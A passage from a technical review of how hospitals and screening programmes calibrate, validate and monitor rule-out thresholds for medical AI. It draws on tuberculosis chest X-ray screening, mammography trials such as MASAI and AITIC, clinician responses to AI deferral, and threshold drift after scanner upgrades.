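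WHO's research programme for tropical diseases, TDR, publishes a toolkit for checking a threshold against local patients, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, call it the most rigorous method but say it requires a full research study, which some programmes can't manage. The Stop TB Partnership lists four strategies, ranging from "set and forget", the least thorough, to the toolkit, the most thorough.

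In Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, Carnimeo and colleagues ran the AI software on 641 stored X-rays from the months before its introduction, when radiologists had referred 35% of people for sputum testing. Using the 224th-highest score, 27, as the threshold would have referred the same share. They started slightly lower, at 25, and then adjusted the threshold to fit the laboratory's capacity of about 30 tests a day for up to 87 people screened.

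| Threshold | People screened | Referred by score | Cases found among those referred | Cases per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 2 | too few to say |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 | 49 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 | 42 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 avoided about 79 referrals per 1,000 people screened, and the programme found about 7 fewer cases. Some of the drop in cases may be due to chance or a change in who came, because the two periods covered different people. The method needs few resources, and it kept the laboratory from falling behind. But it matches only the number of people the radiologists referred, without checking whether the software refers the right people. Software could refer 35% of a population and still miss most of its tuberculosis cases. People without symptoms who scored below the threshold gave no sputum, so the programme can't tell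 how many cases it missed.

### Why published yields differ so much

Yield depends just as heavily on who is in the sample. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The share of films it cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The review prints the four basic counts for each study, which makes it possible to work out the other rates. These are six of the samples:

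| Sample | Abnormal films | Yield | Abnormal films missed | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33% | 0.1% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Health check-ups, South Korea | 11% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 61% | 28.6% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 72% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Hospitals, United Kingdom | 85% | 15.0% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

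The Indian system had the highest yield, but almost every film in its sample was normal, and it missed a third of the abnormal ones. The British system cleared only 15% of its films because only 15% were normal, and it identified nearly all of those normal films. The studies used different products and different definitions of "abnormal", so the table can't isolate the effect of prevalence. It does show that a yield means very little unless the share of abnormal films is also reported.

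The review lists the Danish study at 28%, which is the share of its normal films that the software cleared. The printed counts give 130 of all 1,529 films, or 8.5%, so the true range starts lower than 15%. (The 7.8% quoted for this study earlier leaves out the ten abnormal films among the 130.)

In their review, Vasilev and colleagues suggest expecting a yield of 54.8% in practice. The figure comes from their own study of 575,549 screening X-rays in Moscow, where 45% of films were abnormal and the software raised no false alarms. A perfect record on 315,201 normal films is hard to believe unless the software's output influenced which films counted as normal. Even if the figure is right, it describes screening in Moscow, and a hospital with sicker patients should expect a lower yield. The reviewers themselves rate the overall evidence as low certainty.

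### Locking the threshold before the test

Developers can measure how well a threshold transfers by fixing it before they see any outside data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, did this for BRAVE, a model that analyzes slides of breast tissue. One of its tasks is to assess frozen sections, slices of tissue that a pathologist examines during an operation so that the surgeon can decide how to proceed. The team chose a threshold at which BRAVE ruled out 68 of 101 internal cases without missing a cancer, and did not change it afterwards.

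At three outside hospitals, the locked threshold ruled out 1,062 of 1,994 cases with a negative predictive value of 98.9%, so about 12 of the ruled-out cases were missed cancers. In a later run on consecutive new patients, the negative predictive value was 97.3%. The false omission rate rose from zero to 1.1% and then to 2.7%.

These results should not have been surprising. By the exact bound from the previous section, no misses among 68 cleared cases is compatible with a false omission rate of up to 4.3%, and even that is optimistic when the team picks the threshold on the same cases. Outside the cases used to choose it, the threshold didn't meet Xu and colleagues' condition of no missed cancers, yet they describe the excluded cases as safely excluded. The test was still a good one because it left the threshold unchanged, which exposed the shortfall.

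### The local check, in order

A hospital that wants to use a rule-out threshold can check it in six steps:

1. Write down which patients the system will cover, the software version, the threshold, the error limit and the number of cases to collect.
2. Include every eligible patient in order of arrival, also those with blurred images or images the software can't process.
3. Run the software silently. It scores every case, but nobody involved in the patient's care sees the score.
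4. Find out which patients had the disease, including those the software would have ruled out.
5. Calculate the yield and the upper bound on misses, first for everyone and then for groups chosen in advance.
6. Accept the threshold, re-set it or refuse to use the system for rule-out.

Xu and colleagues ran their last test silently, so BRAVE's predictions had no influence on routine pathology. A silent test protects patients, because everyone still gets the usual reading. It also protects the result, because radiologists who saw the scores might read low-scoring films less carefully, and any disease they overlooked would be missing from the record that the hospital uses to count the software's misses. Hospitals can't learn from a silent test how radiologists behave once the system has taken the easy films away.

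However, the usual reading isn't a sufficient reference standard, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss looks like a correct rule-out until the patient returns with symptoms. Bernstein and colleagues therefore counted every cancer diagnosed within a year of the mammogram. For pneumonia, a few weeks of follow-up might be enough. A breast-screening unit that doesn't want to wait a year can run the software on stored exams with complete follow-up, then use a shorter silent run to check that scores from its current machines look similar.

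### Patients nobody tested

Many studies test for the disease only in people the software flagged. This causes verification bias, an error in estimated accuracy that arises when a patient's score affects whether they are tested. If researchers never test low scorers, they can't find any cases the software missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, show how much can depend on the untested group. They screened 52,835 people in Uganda, and 83% scored below 0.1, the lowest score at which the team asked for sputum. Sensitivity at that threshold is

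D / (D + q × n)

where D is the number of cases found at or above the threshold, n is the number of people below it and q is the share of those people who have tuberculosis. Nobody measured q. Sung and colleagues assumed 0.1%, partly on the basis of another Ugandan study that had tested everyone, and estimated a sensitivity of 89.9%. When they assumed 0.3% instead, the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity fell to 74.5%. Two extra cases per 1,000 people with nearly clean X-rays separate a threshold that roughly meets WHO's 90% target from one that misses a quarter of all cases. To rule out the worse figure, the team would have needed sputum from thousands of people who seemed healthy.

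Selective testing can also make specificity look lower than it is. Fehr and colleagues report a specificity of 55% at a threshold of 39, but they calculated it only among people who had given sputum, most of them because of a raised score. Only 28% of all participants scored 39 or more, so if nobody in the untested group had tuberculosis, specificity in the whole population would be about 72%.

The best remedy is to test everyone during the check, as Fehr and colleagues recommend for future pilots. The next best is to test a random sample of the people the software would clear, then weight the results. Suppose the software would clear 10,000 people, and the hospital tests 2,000 of them at random and finds 2 with the disease. Each tested person represents five people, so the estimate is 10 missed cases, or 0.1%. The upper bound must be based on the 2,000 people tested, so it is about 0.3%.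 Most missed cases are likely to score just below the threshold, so the hospital can sample that range more heavily if it gives those people proportionally less weight.

A statistical model can partly make up for missing test results. In a Kenyan survey, *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, only 8,966 of 61,848 people with usable X-rays had a sputum test. The researchers estimated accuracy for everyone by combining the X-ray scores with symptoms, age, sex, previous tuberculosis and a clinical officer's reading. The reliability of such an estimate depends on the model's assumptions about people who had no test.

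The test may also miss disease. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people who lived with tuberculosis patients, in which a single routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 cases. Software that correctly flagged the other 16 people would be counted as raising 16 false alarms if that test were the only reference.

### Samples with extra disease

Researchers often add diseased cases to a sample, because consecutive patients would include too few. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, Castilla, D’Amorim and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial product on 568 normal and 477 abnormal films from a hospital in São Paulo. The product's maker paid for the study. The best version had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 86.1%. Because 46% of the films in the sample were abnormal, its false omission rate, the share of films labelled normal that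 were actually abnormal, was about 13%. If 5% were abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a rate of 0.9%.

Bayes' rule can correct that part of the problem, but not the effect of how the films were chosen. Castilla and colleagues picked normal films whose reports described a normal chest, and abnormal ones whose reports contained a word such as "pneumonia" or "mass". Films with vaguely worded reports could fall into neither group, and those are probably the hard ones. The team also chose its cut-offs on the same films it reported results on. For both reasons, the figures would probably be lower for real patients.

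Adding diseased patients to the sample is less harmful when a hospital includes every such patient from a given period, whether their disease is mild or severe. It can then estimate sensitivity from those patients and yield from a separate series of consecutive patients.

### Checking groups separately

A threshold that passes overall can still fail in one group of patients. The team should name the groups in advance, because anyone who looks through 20 of them afterwards will probably find one that does badly by chance. Sensible ways to group patients are by age, sex, scanner, referral route and any condition that changes how the disease looks.

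Published differences between groups suggest where to look, but they can't replace checking the threshold on local patients. Chen and colleagues report that several studies found lower sensitivity in people with HIV. Fehr and colleagues found no significant difference, perhaps because over 80% of their participants with HIV were on treatment. In one study Chen and colleagues cite, the software detected 98% of tuberculosis cases in men and 88% in women, but the gap was different for other products and in other countries.

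Giving each patient group its own threshold may improve sensitivity only slightly, even when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. In Uganda, a score of 0.47 corresponded to a 2% chance of a positive sputum test for men under 40, while women of 40 and over reached that risk only at 0.89. Sung and colleagues set separate thresholds for four age and sex groups and compared them with a single threshold of equal specificity. The separate thresholds are harder to run and raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9%.

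The response should depend on the type of error. If the software misses too much disease in a group, the simplest remedy is to stop using it to rule out disease in that group and send all the group's cases to a clinician. Chen and colleagues take this view of HIV, saying that a low score should never delay a test that the patient needs for other reasons. If the software raises too many false alarms in a group, as it does in people who have had tuberculosis before, the result is mainly extra work. Raising the threshold for these patients would risk missing a relapse, so comparing the new X-ray with an old one may be safer.

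Most groups will be too small to show that the software is safe for them. If a group contains 20 diseased patients and the software catches all of them, its true sensitivity in that group could still be as low as 86%. Checks of this size can still reveal a serious failure.

### Accept, re-set or refuse

The hospital can accept the threshold if the upper bound on the miss rate is within the limit and the yield is high enough to be useful. If the observed miss rate is within the limit but the upper bound isn't, the hospital can plan a second, larger run. It shouldn't keep adding patients until the bound drops below the limit, because each extra check makes it more likely that the threshold passes by chance.

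Resetting the threshold makes sense when the software ranks local patients well but the threshold is wrong for them, as in the South African pilot. Evaluators can use the cases that exposed the problem to choose a new threshold, but they have to test it on a new set of patients.

The hospital should refuse if no threshold both meets the limit and rules out enough cases to be useful. With thresholds chosen to miss nothing on internal data, BRAVE ruled out 68.5% of lymph-node cases at outside hospitals but only 8.8% of cases checked for cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. Saving one reading in eleven may not justify the cost and the risk. The hospital should also refuse if it cannot find out what happened to the patients the system would have cleared.

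### Sites with few diseased patients

A small clinic may see 30 cases of the disease in a year. If the software catches all 30, the clinic has shown only that sensitivity is above about 90%. Five such clinics together would have 150 cases, just enough to show a sensitivity above 98% if the software misses none.

Pooling results across clinics works if the clinics use the same software version and have similar equipment and patients. Otherwise the average can hide low sensitivity at one clinic. If true sensitivity is 99.5% at four clinics and 92% at the fifth, the average is 98%. The clinics should also look at where any misses occur. With 30 cases at each clinic, the fifth has a 92% chance of at least one miss, and each of the others has a 14% chance. A clinic with a miss should investigate further before relying on the pooled result.

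A clinic with no partners can choose a threshold well below the one that passed elsewhere. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of cases missed there, but it doesn't prove that the remaining number is within the limit. The clinic can at least compare scores from a few hundred of its patients with those from the original site, which requires no diagnoses. If the software was supposed to clear 30% of patients but would clear 60%, the patients, images or software version differ from those at the original site. A matching share is weaker evidence, for the same reason that matching the radiologists' referral rate in Manila was.

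If neither option gives enough assurance, the clinic can do without rule-out and let the software only reorder the reading list.

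## Testing the whole workflow with clinicians in it

A silent test can't show how clinicians will read once the system has removed the easy cases, or once they see a message that it has withheld its answer. Much of the published evidence on rule-out comes from simulations that assume clinicians will read as they did before.

### Simulating the workflow from stored readings

A retrospective simulation starts with exams that radiologists have already read. The researchers run the AI on each exam and choose a threshold. They count exams that score below it as negative, whatever the radiologist decided, and keep the radiologist's original decision for exams that score above it. This assumes that radiologists would still read the remaining exams the same way, which Fan and colleagues call "consistent behavior".

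They reanalysed a simulation on 26,540 American mammograms with a cancer prevalence of 0.7%. Its sensitivity and specificity translate into these counts per 10,000 women:

| Exams ruled out | Cancers found | False recalls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 645 |
| 20% | 62.7 | 566 |
| 50% | 57.9 | 397 |
| 70% | 53.1 | 268 |
| 90% | 37.7 | 119 |

Because the simulation can only delete recalls, it reveals nothing about whether radiologists get better or worse at reading what is left.

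Radiologists' reading thresholds probably change when AI rules out some exams, because the remaining exams are different. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, ruling out every exam that scored 0.20 or below would raise the share of remaining exams with cancer from 0.76% to 2.2%. Mastrianni and colleagues consider a fixed reading threshold unlikely because radiologists adjust their thresholds when disease becomes more common.

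Fan and colleagues argue that the simulated result is still useful as a lower bound on expected utility, because radiologists would adjust to do better. That holds only if they adjust in the right direction and stay as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue. A radiologist who trusts the AI too much, or who tires after a day of only difficult films, could do worse than the simulation predicts.

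Some simulations need a further assumption about the images. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* models a programme in which radiologists read the full tomosynthesis exam, a three-dimensional mammogram, only for high-risk women, and read a flat synthetic image for the others. Nobody had read the synthetic images, so the researchers substituted readings of ordinary mammograms. If cancers are harder to see on synthetic images, the real programme would find slightly fewer than the simulation did. A radiologist would still read images for every woman, which the researchers say would meet women's demand for a human reading and possible legal requirements.

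### When the AI and the radiologist miss the same patients

As mentioned earlier, rule-out does less harm when the AI's misses overlap with the radiologist's. Mastrianni and colleagues model the overlap with copulas, which are functions that join two separate score distributions into one with a chosen amount of agreement. Suppose the AI clears a share F_A of the patients with cancer, the radiologist would clear a share F_R, and C is the share that both would clear. Then

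joint sensitivity = 1 − F_A − F_R + C

If the AI clears 10% of cancers and the radiologist would clear 20%, the joint sensitivity is 70% plus C, the share of cancers both would clear. If their errors are independent, C is 2% and the pair finds 72% of cancers. If the radiologist would have missed every cancer the AI clears, C is 10% and the pair finds 80%. That is the same as the radiologist alone, so ruling out those exams misses no additional cancers.

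For healthy women, the same formula gives the rate of false recalls, and agreement becomes a disadvantage. Suppose the AI clears 50% of healthy women and the radiologist would clear 90%. If their decisions are unrelated, rule-out lowers the false recall rate from 10% to 5%. If the AI clears only women the radiologist would have cleared, the rate stays at 10%.

In a sample of real data from Emory University in Atlanta, radiologists had flagged about 91 of 119 images with cancer. At one of the thresholds Mastrianni and colleagues tried, the AI cleared 15% of the cancer images and half of the healthy ones. If the AI's errors had been unrelated to the radiologists' errors, this would have removed about 14 of the 91 detections. It removed only about 8, because the AI tended to clear cancers that the radiologists had also missed. On healthy images, the AI's decisions were almost independent of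 the radiologists', so false alarms fell by about half.

The overlap was stronger in a Stockholm dataset, where a commercial AI outperformed the radiologists. With the threshold set to clear half of the healthy women, specificity rose by 4 to 7 percentage points in every band of breast density, and sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 points. But in the densest breasts, radiologists found only 52% of cancers, with or without the AI. Rule-out added no misses there because the radiologists also missed the cancers that the AI missed.

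The theory also shows that overlap has the opposite effect when the AI rules patients in. If a positive result from either the AI or the radiologist is enough for a recall, the AI helps most by finding cancers the radiologist misses. A product that misses the same cancers as the radiologists is therefore safer for rule-out but less useful for rule-in. A programme that wants one product for both jobs has to measure the two effects separately. It can estimate both from stored exams if it has the AI's scores, the radiologists' decisions and the final diagnoses.

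### Learning when the clinician does better

An ordinary confidence threshold does not account for the clinician's accuracy. Suppose a rule defers any case where the model has more than a 10% chance of error. If the model has a 15% chance of misreading a film and the radiologist has a 30% chance, the rule passes the film to the reader who is more likely to get it wrong. If the model has an 8% chance of error and the radiologist has a 2% chance, the rule leaves the film with the model, although the radiologist is more likely to read it correctly.

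Learning to defer tries to avoid both mistakes by training the system on clinicians' answers as well as on diagnoses. In the notation used earlier, f is the model's answer and g is 1 when the system releases it and 0 when it defers. With m for the clinician's answer and c for the cost of a reading, measured in errors, the system tries to minimise

E[g × ℓ(f, Y) + (1 − g) × (ℓ(m, Y) + c)]

The best rule defers a case when the model's chance of error is greater than the clinician's chance of error plus c, the penalty for having a clinician read it. Chow's rule is the special case in which that sum is the same for every patient.

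CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and its partners published in 2023, is a well-known medical example. It leaves an existing AI model unchanged. It learns at which scores to accept the model's answer and at which to defer to a clinician, using the model's scores, clinicians' past decisions and the confirmed diagnoses. Its developers tested it on stored mammograms and chest X-rays, so their results also assume that clinicians behave consistently. Any system of this kind also learns the strengths and weaknesses of particular clinicians, which may differ from those of clinicians at another hospital.

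Konuk and colleagues later tested a simpler system that defers based only on the model's certainty, but they counted the doctors' errors too when evaluating it. They used ultrasound images from 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours and about 14 doctors' assessments of each exam, and checked the answers against tissue samples. The joint systems did better than either the doctors or the model alone. On images from machines absent from the training data, their F1 score was about 4% higher than either one's, and they used 75% less of the doctors' time.

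Referring more cases to doctors helped only up to a point, because the doctors eventually began to overrule correct answers from the model. One method did best when the model decided 60% of cases, and another did best at 95%. The reported gains are somewhat optimistic, because Konuk and colleagues chose the best settings using the same patients on whom they reported the results. Cases from unfamiliar hospitals and machines also had to be referred more often.

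Their framework takes the doctors' assessments as fixed, so it can't capture what a doctor does after learning that the model was unsure.

### How clinicians respond when the AI defers

Jabbour and colleagues tested that response directly. They asked 259 clinicians at hospitals in nine American states to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases based on 45 real patients. Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the team randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the model's predictions or the display described earlier, which withheld potentially harmful ones. Three of those six cases included at least one potentially harmful prediction.

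The results below cover only the conditions on which the model's predictions were potentially harmful. A false negative here means not giving a treatment that the patient needed.

| | Treatment accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Clinicians withheld a needed treatment in 42% of cases when the model deferred, compared with 31% when there was no AI, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy was also lower when the model deferred (55% against 62%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Overtreatment was nearly the same in both conditions. A simulation would have missed the increase in withheld treatment because it would have assumed that clinicians perform the same after a deferral as they do without AI.

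The no-AI cases always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference between them and the cases with AI. The comparison between the two displays is stronger because the team randomised it. Hiding a wrong prediction greatly reduced overtreatment but didn't reduce undertreatment at all. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

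Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" as a hint that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that the message did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diagnoses. This second explanation applies only when a system hides some predictions and shows others. In an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment that they cite, the system either showed or withheld its whole answer, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

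Experience with AI may matter. The false negative rate was 13 points higher under deferral than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. However, the study was too small to test such subgroups formally, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so a hospital can't assume that a training session would have the same effect.

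The withholding was close to ideal. It relied on the known diagnoses, so it hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real system would let some wrong predictions through and hide more of the correct ones. The clinicians were also answering an online survey for a $50 gift card, with no patient present. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a ward, but the experiment shows that a team can't assume clinicians' usual error rate holds for deferred cases.

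Rule-out might instead lead radiologists to recall more patients, because they know that the software has removed the low-risk exams and that every remaining one looked suspicious enough to keep. Prospective trials are needed to test whether this happens.

### MASAI

The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening is MASAI, which assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on the mammogram's risk score, and helped them detect cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's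 last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* describes the first row as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly showed that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than the team's 20% limit, but it didn't show a reduction.

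The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. According to the counts in Telegraph India, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have surfaced within two years. Some would probably have appeared at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises in either case, because each extra cancer found counts as a success.

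The reading workload fell by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to a single reader. The two figures are consistent, since one reading for 90% of exams and two for the rest make 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The reduction can't exceed 50% as long as every exam gets at least one reading.

MASAI doesn't test full rule-out, because even the lowest-risk exams went to a radiologist, who could recall the woman whatever the AI's score. The trial supports removing the second reader from most exams when the first has AI support. To estimate the effect of removing the first reader too, we would need to know how many cancers the single readers found among the low-risk exams.

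Several other breast-screening projects also keep a human reader. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes the British EDITH trial, which covers 700,000 women at 30 sites and tests AI in place of the second reader. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it wouldn't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

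Clinics in the United States and Hungary and the screening programme of the Danish Capital Region already use AI routinely, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading raised cancer detection by about 1 per 1,000 women, while recalls fell by 20.5% and the reading workload by 33.5%.

### AITIC

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the Spanish AITIC trial, which went further by testing a workflow in which most mammograms would get no human reading. Elías-Cabot and colleagues enrolled 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 at routine screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. A commercial system gave each exam a risk category from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, exams in categories 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading,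 and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

Every exam also went through standard double reading without AI, so no woman in the trial relied on the AI alone. This paired design makes the comparison precise because both strategies were used on the same women. The double reading also checks the exams that the AI ruled out.

| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exams with no human reading | 19,917 (63.6%) | none |
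| Radiologist readings | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Recall rate | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with about a third of the readings. But it combines rule-out with AI support for the remaining exams, and the two have different effects. Sorting the 252 cancers by who found them helps to separate them:

| Cancers | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by both strategies | 174 |
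| Found only by the AI strategy | 54 |
| Found only by standard reading, after the AI strategy's radiologists had read the exam | 13 |
| Found only by standard reading, after the AI had ruled the exam out | 11 |

All 54 extra cancers came from exams that radiologists read with AI support. Rule-out could only lose cancers, and it lost 11, or 5.6% of those that standard reading found. A programme that gave radiologists AI support for every exam might have found most of the 54 and the 11 as well, but radiologists would have had to read the exams that rule-out spared them. Having fewer exams to read may also have helped the radiologists concentrate, and the trial can't separate that benefit from the effect of the AI support.

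Eleven cancers among 19,917 unread exams is a rate of 5.5 per 10,000, with a 95% upper bound of about 9. Neither figure includes cancers that both strategies missed, which only follow-up would reveal.

Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis exams, although tomosynthesis accounted for less than half of the exams ruled out. The rate was roughly 10 per 10,000 for tomosynthesis and 2 per 10,000 for ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but the gap is large enough that a programme using tomosynthesis should check its threshold separately.

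The trial also shows how much a simulated result can differ from the real one. Applying the rule-out threshold to the standard readings would have predicted 187 detected cancers (the 198 found by standard reading minus the 11 in exams the threshold ruled out) and a recall rate of at most 4.8%. The real AI strategy found 228 cancers and recalled 5.5% of women. Its radiologists recalled about 15% of the exams they read. Even if every recall under standard reading had come from those same exams, the rate would have been only 13%.

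Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says that the trial's recall rate was non-inferior, while OncoDaily says that it wasn't. OncoDaily must be right, because the margin was a 5% relative increase and the observed increase was 14.8%. Recalls fell in Denmark and rose in Córdoba, so a programme can't use either result to predict its own recall rate.

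The paired design can't measure the effect of rule-out on interval cancers. When standard reading found one of the 11 cancers, doctors could treat it, so nobody can know whether it would otherwise have shown up before the next round. The radiologists may also have behaved differently from how they would in a real rule-out programme, because a separate double reading protected every woman they cleared.

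### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

The evidence for leaving chest X-rays unread is thinner. Of the 11 studies in the review by Vasilev and colleagues, only two were prospective. One was their own study in Moscow, where the software missed 290 abnormal films among the roughly 315,000 it cleared (0.09%). The other was the Singapore hospital study, in which software sorted films as normal, non-urgent or urgent. The study of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates examined software after deployment but was retrospective.

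The miss rates in these studies measure how well the software agrees with reference labels on the films it clears, not what happens to patients whose films no one reads. The review concludes that these systems are ready for clinical practice but notes that comprehensive trials under real-world conditions are scarce. Without such trials, the evidence supports further testing more than routine use.

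Autonomous AI has been used for longer in retinal screening for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which gives a result without a clinician interpreting the photographs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018) and reported a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. As with the cognitive screening in Akita, missing 13% of cases is easier to accept when the people screened would otherwise have had no exam, provided they return for their next screening.

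### What a direct test would require

A direct test of rule-out would randomly assign low-scoring exams to ordinary reading or to no reading, then count the interval cancers in each group. The AITIC figures allow a rough estimate of the trial's size. Suppose 10 in 10,000 low-scoring women have an interval cancer after ordinary reading, and leaving their exams unread adds the 5.5 cancers per 10,000 that standard readers found in Córdoba. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 66,000 low-scoring women in each group. If 64% of exams score low, the trial would have to screen roughly 208,000 women, about twice as many as MASAI did.

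This estimate assumes that every additional missed cancer causes symptoms before the next screening. If only half do, the trial would need about 236,000 low-scoring women in each group, or around 740,000 screened. EDITH is close to that size, but a human still reads every mammogram in it.

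## Monitoring for drift and re-setting the threshold

Local checks and trials test a threshold on the patients, scanners and software of one period. These keep changing after deployment, but the threshold stays fixed. Drift is any such change that alters how many patients the threshold clears or how many of the cleared patients are ill.

### What each kind of change does

In the invented emergency department from the first section, a threshold of 0.10 cleared 600 of every 1,000 patients, including 3 of the 50 with pneumonia. The table shows how those figures could change if the threshold stayed at 0.10. The sizes of the changes are also invented.

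| Change | Cleared per 1,000 | Pneumonia among them | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Pneumonia becomes twice as common | 572 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Cases become milder, and sensitivity falls from 94% to 88% | 603 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Doctors refer more low-risk patients, and 2% have pneumonia | 617 | 1 | 0.2% |
| A scanner upgrade raises all scores | 430 | 1 | 0.2% |
| A scanner upgrade lowers all scores | 720 | 6 | 0.8% |

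A shift toward milder cases is the hardest change to notice. Misses double, but the yield rises by only 3 patients in 1,000 because few of the patients have pneumonia.

A scanner upgrade changes the yield much more. If it raises scores, radiologists get 170 extra films per 1,000 patients and will ask why. If it lowers them, radiologists get 120 fewer, and the problem may take longer to notice because the drop looks like the reduction in workload the department bought the software to achieve.

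A new version of the AI can cause any of these results, because the same score may no longer mean the same risk, as in the South African tuberculosis survey. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that commercial mammography models get regular updates.

### Two thresholds that stopped fitting

The clearest documented case of an update shifting an AI's output comes from breast screening in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI, on 55,916 stored exams from 2016 to 2019. At the vendor's standard threshold, the AI would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with the 5% the screening service had recalled. The vendor then set a local threshold, which lowered the monthly recall rate on the original machine software to 8–13%.

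But on four of the five mammography machines, the rate then jumped to between 24% and 39%. The jump came at a different time on each machine and coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. The AI had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed in about the same range. The vendor had to set two thresholds, 0.27 for exams before the upgrade and 0.43 for exams after it. With both in place, the AI would have recalled 13% of women and caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

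The fifth machine never got the upgrade during the study. Applying the new threshold of 0.43 there would have risked missing cancers, because they would still have received the old, lower scores. Each machine's threshold therefore has to match its software, and a single setting for the whole hospital may be wrong for some patients.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) says that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the eye. It reports a roughly fourfold rise in recalls and links the rise to version 1.10 of the machine's software. But the monthly rates fit a threefold rise better, and the image files showed a move from version 1.7 to 1.8, so a hospital shouldn't rely on either version number as a warning.

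Mackenzie and colleagues audited 498 British mammography machines of seven models and found that each model was running between two and seven software versions. Sites had also chosen different image processing and X-ray doses. Such differences could change AI scores, but the audit didn't measure this, and many may have no effect.

The other case involved a live system. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI silently at two London screening services over the winter of 2023–24. They had set its thresholds on exams from 2016, aiming for a recall rate at most 2 percentage points above the first human reader's.

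| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks or so | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| After the threshold was re-set | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Re-setting the threshold brought service 1 to the edge of the target but left service 2 well outside it. The AI ranked exams equally well in the old and new data, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in both, so the problem was the threshold. Newer scanners were one likely cause. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, and the mix of patients had changed.

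Recall rates were the only measure available so soon, and they can't show whether a re-set threshold misses more cancers. The whole live run included 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to tell whether it does.

### From daily signals to yearly ones

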